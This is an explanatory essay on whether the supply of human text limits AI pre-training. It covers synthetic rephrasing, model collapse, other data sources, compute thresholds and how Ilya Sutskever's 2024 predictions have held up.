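Models can easily produce enough text. In 2024, OpenAI's models alone were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But another model may not be able to learn anything from this text that it couldn't have learned from the text the first models were trained on.

Rephrasing is the method with the most evidence behind it. A small model rewrites a web page in another style, such as questions and answers, while keeping the facts. This works better than repeating the same text, because memorising one wording doesn't help the new model predict another. Tramel's lecture collects the measurements. Maini and colleagues found that 85 billion rephrased tokens were about as useful as 300 billion tokens of ordinary web text. The developers of Kimi K2 found that ten different rephrasings, each used once, worked at least as well as one rephrasing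 used ten times.

Rephrasing also takes little compute. In Tramel's example, a model with 12 billion parameters writes 1.9 trillion tokens using about 15 per cent of the compute needed to train a model with 8 billion parameters on the full dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens.

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models and got the best results when about a third of the text was rephrased. This mixture reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone, but rephrased text by itself was no better than web text. Most of these results measure how quickly a model learns. Faster learning doesn't guarantee that a model will eventually learn more from a fixed set of original texts, which is what matters to a laboratory running out of text.

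Text written by models can add something new to training data where a program can check it. If a model writes a million solutions to programming problems and the developer keeps only those that pass their tests, what remains is more reliable than the model that wrote it. Akter and colleagues made reasoning data, mostly mathematics, a fifth of the training text for a model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 50 per cent on programming tests, against 41 per cent without the reasoning data. After reinforcement learning, the gap on a harder test was larger, 32 per cent against 13. History and law usually have no such checker, and in 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought that synthetic data had reliably helped only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and programming.

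### When models trained on model output get worse

Many people expect synthetic text to ruin models, mainly because of an experiment that Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared and the text became increasingly similar. They called this model collapse.

Suppose a fact appears in one in 10,000 sentences, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 sentences. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the fact. If none does, a model trained only on those sentences cannot learn the fact, and neither can later generations trained the same way. Repeating this process gradually removes rare facts but keeps common ones.

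The collapse depends on each generation's text replacing the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that it doesn't happen when developers keep the original human text and add synthetic text to it. In the example, the fact would still be in the original 10,000 sentences. Rephrasing is safer still, because every new passage starts from a human one. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from rephrased text, but they did see it when a large share of the training text was textbook-style passages that a model had composed from scratch.

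Model collapse is a danger for careless developers, but it is weak evidence that synthetic data can't work, because laboratories can keep the web pages they collected before AI-written text became common. The more serious worry is that text generated only from what a model has learned will leave out whatever the model hasn't learned, and more text of that kind won't fill the gap.

### Images, video and private text

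Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the images on the web are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and the video to 1,350 trillion, counting 30 tokens for each image or second of video. Adding these to the 510 trillion tokens of unfiltered text would make the stock about four times as large. If the need for data doubles every year, the larger stock would last two years longer. This assumes that a second of video is as useful for training a language model as 30 tokens of text, for which there is little evidence.

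The same researchers estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens of private text. Using all of it would postpone the shortage by about a year and a half. They don't expect this to happen because it would gravely violate users' privacy, much of the text is low quality, and it belongs to rival companies.

The use of human writing has been compared to a "literal gold rush" (Fortune, 2024), and companies have been paying publishers and forums for access. But the amounts for sale are small. Tramel roughly estimates 1 trillion to 2 trillion tokens for forums such as Reddit and at most 1 trillion for news, books and academic work. Buying text can therefore improve a training set but hardly enlarge it. Paying people to write more would help even less. Ten million people typing all day, every day, would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages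 would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Where the limit begins to matter

Nesov estimates that a shortage of text will not seriously hinder pre-training runs below about 6 × 10²⁷ operations. He assumes 50 trillion unique tokens that are at least somewhat useful, five passes over them, and 60 tokens per parameter for a dense model. Fifteen passes would raise the limit to 5 × 10²⁸, with some loss of quality. On these assumptions, the run of 4.2 × 10²⁷ operations would have enough text, while the Fairwater run would need nearly eight passes.

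Villalobos and colleagues get the same two numbers from a different calculation, 6 × 10²⁷ operations for models trained on extra text and 5 × 10²⁸ for compute-optimal ones. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations rely on the experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues and on guesses about how much web text is good enough to train on. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* (2024) assumes 100 trillion tokens and 20 passes over them, and gets 1.6 × 10²⁹ operations. By the repetition formula, though, those 20 passes would be worth less than a single pass over 12 times as much text.

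In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Nesov expected natural text to run out around 2029. He has since called this his baseline expectation rather than a confident prediction, because nearly all public research assumed unlimited text, and companies may find ways around the problem if they spend years looking. That seems right. The best guess from public evidence is that a shortage will begin to limit scaling between 2027 and 2030, most likely by making each increase in compute bring less improvement than the scaling law predicts, rather than by stopping progress suddenly.

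### How Sutskever's premises have held up

Compute has kept growing, as he said it would, while the amount of human text has grown only slowly. A larger run does need more tokens, but the argument is weak in assuming that these must come from new text. Some can be repeated or rephrased, which is only slightly worse than using new text at first, though the gap grows later.

Gemini 3 and the fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 show that pre-training could still improve a year or two after his talk, and people often cite them as proof that he was wrong. But he had set no date, and these runs were probably too small to test the prediction. If GPT-6 Astra's training took 6 × 10²⁶ operations and all of them went to pre-training, it would have used about 45 trillion tokens at the dense ratio and 110 trillion at Nesov's. A large laboratory could probably supply either amount by going through its data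 once or twice. OpenAI also measured its loss on code, where models can generate and check new training material most easily, so the chart is weak evidence about the supply of good prose.

Text may have become a constraint earlier than these totals imply. OpenAI's engineers said that data partly limited progress on GPT-4.5, a smaller run than Astra. They may have been short of particular kinds of text, such as expert reasoning, and an estimate of the whole web can't show that shortage.

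Tramel claims that synthetic pre-training is now how developers build frontier models. If so, pre-training as people knew it in 2024 may already have ended, and the laboratories are doing the "souped-up" kind that Sutskever mentioned as one way forward. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how much of their training text comes from models or how often they repeat the rest, so outsiders can't tell how much pre-training has changed.

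Sutskever's doubt about another hundredfold increase in compute is harder to judge. Pachocki links a fall in loss to solving long-open mathematical problems, which many people would call a transformation. That fall probably took a few dozen times GPT-4's compute, along with better methods. Reinforcement learning also helped solve the problems, and Sutskever could reply that the models still learn far less from each example than a person does. No laboratory has yet trained a model with 100 times the compute of the best ones from November 2025.
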